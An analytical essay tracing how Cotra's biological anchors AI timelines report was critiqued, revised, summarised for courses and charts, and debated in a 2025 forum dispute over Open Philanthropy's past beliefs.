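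If that pattern holds, progress can't be divided into separate shares for computation and algorithms, because companies had to build bigger computers to get the full value of a 2017 invention. This is the best defence of Alexander's sentence, but it works less well for the most recent progress, since models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training computation. Gains that depend on scale would also help explain why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, since they measured everything at the modest scale needed to match a 2012 network.

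### An adjustment with no date attached

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, raised a problem with the starting point for algorithmic progress in Cotra's model. Alexander found it interesting enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how much worse artificial designs were than the brain partly by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the machine learning of 2020 and would have suggested much the same gap twenty years earlier or later.

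Suppose somebody had applied the method in 2000 and obtained the same compute requirement for that year's algorithms as the report gave for those of 2020. At a halving every 2.5 years, the requirement should have fallen 256-fold by 2020, but somebody applying the method afresh that year would have obtained the original figure again. At the measured rate of threefold a year, the two answers for 2020 would differ by a factor of more than three billion.

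Part 3 of the report partly supports Schneider-Joseph. He gives the penalty as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, but the model uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, only one order of magnitude more than the brain. Cotra writes that this adjustment reflects how sophisticated designs seemed "as of 2020", so she meant it to apply to that year. She doesn't give a rule for how it would have differed in another year.

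Other parts of the training requirement do depend on the networks that existed in 2020. Cotra took the ratio of computation to parameters from the largest networks of the time, and based the amount of data on measurements of existing networks. Both would have been different in 2000. Schneider-Joseph's point therefore undermines only one term of the formula, but that term is influential because a tenfold change in it changes the training requirement about sixtyfold.

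Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. In 2022 Hobbhahn had disputed the size of the adjustment, but for other reasons. Yudkowsky came closer when he argued that AI needs less computation as people learn more, and that we can't infer from biology how much they know in a given year. Schneider-Joseph found the specific number this argument applies to.

### Cotra's own later dates

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. The main reason was a lower bar for TAI, not faster algorithms. She now pictured an AI that could automate most AI research, with the wider transformation following soon after. She had also come to doubt that a model would need years-long training signals to become good at programming and machine learning experiments,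 which give quick feedback. This made short horizons, which require far less computation, seem more plausible.

She also thought that useful AI would attract more money and speed up research before TAI arrived, a feedback loop that the report had left out. After two more years of progress, she saw no strong reason to doubt that deep learning would work. Her new estimate of how much computation a dollar bought was nearly ten times the old one, which also shortened her timeline.

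So Cotra took ten years off her forecast mostly because she changed her mind about what an AI would have to do and how it could learn to do it. Much of the shift for Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and Crox also came from a lower training requirement. Of the inputs, algorithmic progress has the clearest measured error, but nobody can yet measure the training requirement, so an error there could be larger and go unnoticed.

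Her most recent detailed forecasts, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, cover 2026 and give no new median for TAI. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. She thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen by December, but saw a real possibility of extreme outcomes in 2028, 2030 or 2032.

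Some of these forecasts have already proved cautious. Her median forecast for the longest task time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance to a horizon too long to measure well, probably around 40 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, at the upper end of her forecast. When she reviewed her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had overestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and greatly underestimated its revenue.

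### Yudkowsky's early date and his reasons for it

Yudkowsky expected TAI well before 2050 but published no median. The nearest thing to a date that Alexander could find in 2022 was Yudkowsky's even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Alexander described as not entirely serious.

Opinion has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. With an automated coder, a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. These are still forecasts, and an automated coder is not the same as TAI, so Yudkowsky's expectation looks much better than Cotra's median but has not come true.

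Some of his reasons have held up better than others. He thought developers would find some other method before gradient descent on enormous networks succeeded. He also suspected that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving soon after it, but they kept improving. Alexander saw no change by 2026 that he considered a new paradigm. The largest change he found came in 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and he thought it too small to undermine the report's model.

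Alexander nevertheless credits Yudkowsky with what he calls disjunctive reasoning. On this reading, TAI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better, and the first turned out to be right. The credit is generous, because Yudkowsky had discounted the deep learning route, calling it "probably false" that Cotra's design would work at all.

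Yudkowsky deserves more credit than Alexander gives him on algorithmic progress, the input that proved wrong. He objected that Cotra's rate implied researchers without the Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, the older kind of network already needed 26 times as much at 3e16 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what GPT-2 took to train, and the gap was widening. Some of the Transformer's advantage comes from refinements made after GPT-2, but the result still fits his objection much better than a halving of the required computation every two or three years.

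## How the write-ups spread and what they did for the report's standing

By March 2025, users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the connected Effective Altruism Forum had linked 176 times to *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report. The list of links under the announcement shows the date of each one and the points it earned from other users' votes.

| Year | Posts | Comments |
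|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from September) | 11 | 5 |
| 2021 | 52 | 9 |
| 2022 | 43 | 9 |
| 2023 | 33 | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 | 2 |
| 2025 (to March) | 2 | 0 |

Twenty-six of the posts appear twice because their authors put them on both forums, leaving 124 distinct posts. Judging by their titles, 16 are about the report, its method or Cotra's dates. Another 20 are newsletters, digests and yearly reviews, including 12 issues of Shah's newsletter. The other 88 are mostly about other questions in AI forecasting or AI safety, though one is about genetic engineering and another about "fixing adolescence".

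Fifty of the links predate Karnofsky's lay summary of 31 August 2021, so forum users were citing the report before most of the write-ups existed. The number of links then fell to 11 in 2024, even though far more people were interested in AI by then.

A writer who included a link knew of the report and thought it worth pointing to, but may not have read it, since anyone who wanted a source for "2050" could link to the announcement. The list also has large gaps. It omits Yudkowsky's critique, and it includes Alexander's 2022 post only as a copy that someone put on the forum in August 2023, eighteen months after he published it on his blog.

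Votes are an even poorer guide to what people used. Teachers and later writers relied on Karnofsky's summary (50 points), Ho's explainer (43 on one forum and 38 on the other) and Shah's newsletter (28). Cotra's 2022 update (293) and Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky (149) both scored higher.

### Reading lists, podcasts and courses

In July 2022 a forum member collected the summaries, responses and rebuttals in a single post and starred the ones to read first, choosing them mainly for brevity and also for importance. Karnofsky's summary has a star, but the report, which is more than 200 pages long, does not.

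The list also includes five recordings from 2021 and 2022 in which Cotra explains her work. Among them are her AXRP interview with Filan, a 40-minute segment of an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and a question session in which only about a quarter of the time is spent on timelines. The compiler added some of these after a reader suggested more accessible introductions. Listeners heard the argument from its author, but in the AXRP interview, at least, she simplified effective horizon length in much the same way as the written summaries. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) also released a reading of Alexander's retrospective less than a month after he published it.

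Courses mostly assigned the write-ups. An online introduction to AGI safety, run from Cambridge in 2021, set Karnofsky's summary as a half-hour reading for the first week. Its latest cohort had about 150 participants. The course outline called Cotra's report the most comprehensive on the subject and said it concluded that training would probably be feasible within four decades. This is a fair paraphrase, since the model's probability for 2060 is 55% to 60% and "feasible" preserves the distinction between being able to afford a training run and having TAI.

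Two years later MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, assigned Parts I and II of Alexander's 2022 post, with an estimated reading time of 27 minutes. These parts cover the report and Yudkowsky's critique but not the replies. One suggested discussion question was which quantitative estimates in models such as Cotra's the participants disagreed with. The post's requirements for the neural network anchors were 10 to 100 times lower than Cotra's medians, so anyone who relied on the post without following its links would have been judging the lower figures.

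Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that he drew on Karnofsky and Shah, and he remarks on the "small cottage industry" of summarising the report. The account MATS participants read was therefore based partly on other summaries.

CeSIA's textbook, which repeats Ho's reversed weights, cites him almost throughout its appendix on the report. It cites Cotra once, for the observation that people read three or four words a second. Ho quotes the same sentence in a footnote, so the appendix could have been written without consulting the report.

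Students who did name the report might still remember a different number from the one its critics attacked. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a course participant gives about an 80% chance of TAI by the end of the century, crediting mainly Cotra's work, and adds Karnofsky's figure of two in three. For someone deciding whether AI deserves attention, the figure for 2100 may well matter more than the median.

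By 2026 teachers had newer material. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the outline of a reading group at MIT, lists scaling, capability trends and "time-horizon forecasting" for its week on timelines, but not biological anchors.

### Charts and answers for general readers

The median reached a much wider public through Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), an article by Max Roser. Its chart of forecasts shows Cotra's estimate on its own line, alongside the answers of 812 AI experts and 315 forecasters on the website Metaculus. Roser calls her study "detailed and influential", recommends reading it, and cites both the forum announcement and the report.

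Roser's short account conveys Cotra's uncertainty better than most of the longer summaries. He gives 2050 as her median date for transformative AI to become "possible and affordable", with 2040 as her aggressive median and 2090 as her conservative one, and adds that she revised the median to 2040 in 2022. He also warns that the forecasts on the chart concern different kinds of AI. He is less helpful on the method, naming only the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. The same month, the World Economic Forum republished the article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023).

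*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a page of questions and answers for newcomers, gives the same two medians and links to the report in its forum version. It attributes the change from 2050 to 2040 to AI developments in the intervening two years. Those developments contributed, but Cotra's main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI would have to do, so a reader would think the evidence had changed her estimate more than it had.

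### What people said about its influence

Ho gives the most direct testimony about the report's influence and readership. He wrote for Epoch AI in June 2022 that, anecdotally, people had already used its results in AI governance work, and that it had probably had a major influence on many safety researchers. He doesn't name a policy or decision that changed. He also thought few people had read the report in full because it was so long. If he was right about both its influence and its readership, much of the influence must have come through summaries, graphs and conversation.

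Alexander expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding. He based this on the size of the funder, which had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field. It was a reasonable guess in 2022, but it isn't evidence about any particular grant.

Karnofsky was one of the people deciding on grants. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he called the method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning the largest apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He also described it as a tool for adjusting one's timelines, not a complete forecast. His own median was about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's.

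In a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures, listing things that might warm or cool the planet, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. When people asked for his views on timelines, he first asked whether they had read the report. If they hadn't, he explained its framework and why he thought every discussion should begin there.

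Karnofsky had used climate models to make nearly the opposite point, that Cotra's model was too incomplete to identify a likely year. The two views can be reconciled, because Kokotajlo was praising the model's structure, not its date. He objected to people averaging the report's median with a date from another method and using the result. Someone who thought data was the real bottleneck, for example, could still use the framework by entering a trend for data instead. This advice was of little use to people who knew the report only as "50% by 2050".

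### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked people on 20 December 2025 to correct his account of Open Philanthropy's history. He believed that the funder and the wider effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken views about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. He thought these views had controlled funding and that the movement had promoted them at the expense of better ones. His main example on timelines was Cotra's median, which was thirty years away. He posted the thread on both forums, and a podcast that narrates LessWrong posts with at least 125 points also recorded his opening statement.

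His best evidence is his recollection that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's report and a risk estimate by Joe Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that his institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding, or had the organisation's publicity behind them, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, not whether staff had been free to disagree.

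Several people who had summarised or defended the report replied to him in the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Shah accepted part of the charge. He wrote that if one had to assign the organisation a belief around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years, and that he had some knowledge of this beyond the public record. But William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report's forecast, and that some close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

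Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The hosts took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, because they feared attracting people who would see that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, it suggests that Cotra's median was later than some influential people privately believed, and that the public heard the later date partly because others kept quiet.

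Open Philanthropy's median forecast for AGI is a poor guide to how it spent its money. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that most of its AI safety funding went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than Yudkowsky's account implied. He said many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, whatever their median forecast. He pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of AGI within 20 years was above 10%, and that this belief was important to giving the cause such high priority.

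Karnofsky thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was ample reason for urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without fully forecasting its price. He also thought some people with the shortest timelines would have made worse decisions, because they wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy.

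The 2016 statement is the only evidence here written at the time. The rest is recollection by people with a stake in the answer, and nobody in the thread checked what the grants had been for. Still, the statement is enough to refute the simplest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that the funder behaved as if AI were 30 years away.

Yudkowsky replied that researchers who know what a funder believes will shape their work to please it, even if nobody asks them to. This argument doesn't depend on the grants themselves. Shah recalled his frustration when an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him a personal opinion, to keep grantees from adopting it. Yudkowsky also cited a contest in which the organisation had invited people to change its views and, by his account, given all the money to critics who argued for later AI and lower risk. He suspected that hired forecasters had also tried to please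 the funder. A commenter answered that the superforecasters had expected far less spending on training runs than Cotra did, and so had disagreed with the funder by much more than flattery would explain. Yudkowsky conceded that they might have been honestly wrong.

His argument about publicity is stronger. Cotra had warned that her conclusions didn't represent an "institutional view", but Karnofsky then centred a series for lay readers on them, and courses and reading lists directed people to his version. Shah thought the organisation had published its reports to improve the discussion, not to promote a set of beliefs. Shah may be right about the motive, but it didn't change which date reached the public.

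People at Open Philanthropy did forecast earlier dates for AGI, but those forecasts either came late or counted for little under Yudkowsky's test. Davidson's model, which put AGI about ten years earlier than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on it confirmed that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore didn't prompt the work, but the organisation hadn't published it before ChatGPT came out. Cotra's own revision to 2040 appeared before ChatGPT, in August 2022, but Yudkowsky had already ruled out forum posts by mid-level staff because an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting on it.

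Yudkowsky had blamed the movement's Oxford branch in particular. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied with the results of a 2017 exercise he had run with staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's, and their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. This spread is good evidence that the movement had no single timeline, but the exercise covered a different institution from the one that funded Cotra's report.

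Kokotajlo's answer suggests that the report helped to make him one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, so it did not only push people towards later dates. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought correct, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people shouldn't admit that their intuition comes first. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions but said that working with this model had changed his. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a sound argument on the method, whichever date it gave.

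### Verdicts from 2020 to 2026

The report was still a draft in 2020, and its author wanted corrections, but by 2022 it had become the standard reference, even for people who rejected it. Ho called it one of the first serious attempts at a concrete framework for forecasting transformative AI, and Alexander was willing to give it a little weight after working through Yudkowsky's objections. In 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it the "landmark" timelines forecast of the early 2020s but judged its forecast date no longer plausible.

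The write-ups probably did more than anything else to make the report a standard reference, and they supplied the terms people used to argue about it. For example, when Shah, one of the report's earliest summarisers, explained in 2025 why Yudkowsky's critique hadn't convinced him, he quoted the verdict in Alexander's 2022 summary that the report deserved more than "an update of literally zero".

Forecasts that changed because of a write-up are much harder to find. Yudkowsky thought his critique had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Eight months after he published it, Cotra changed her median forecast, but mostly for other reasons.

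The Metaculus forecast that Our World in Data uses offers a rough check on timing. Its median was 2058 in March 2022, the month after Alexander's post, and fell to 2040 by July, before Cotra announced her revision. Roser attributes the change to a run of AI breakthroughs that spring. The debate might also have influenced forecasters, but the new AI systems were more recent than both Alexander's post and Yudkowsky's critique.

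Later changes followed the same pattern. Karnofsky wrote in the 2025 thread that he now put the chance of TAI above 50% by about 2031, and that Kokotajlo had been closer to right in an earlier exchange between them. Alexander gave Hobbhahn's 2022 review a prominent place in his account only in 2026, after measurements had supported Hobbhahn on algorithmic progress. Progress in AI made people take the criticism more seriously, though it had been available for more than three years.

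Shah agrees that Cotra's dates were too late, but he attributes this mainly to her model leaving out how AI would speed up research before TAI arrived. He also thinks Open Philanthropy looks good in retrospect, since it acted on the chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did. He considers biological anchors a flawed way to predict timelines, but better than any other method people have tried.

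Not everyone in the thread accepted that the forecast had failed. One commenter read Yudkowsky's half-serious predictions as implying a median between 2028 and 2030, and thought he would be closer than Cotra if an AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037. The commenter gave that a 55% chance, which makes Yudkowsky only slightly more likely to be the closer of the two. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly said he didn't know, which he considered better than writing a long forecast that was wrong.

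Barnett, one of the report's critics in 2022, pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, a much higher bar than most people mean by AGI. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable under Cotra's definition, and his own was 2045. The write-ups had blurred this difference. Alexander's 2022 post introduces the report as an estimate of when "human-level AI" would arrive, and his retrospective compares the report's date with current forecasts for AGI. Some of the twenty-year error Alexander found in Cotra's forecast may therefore come from comparing forecasts of two different events.
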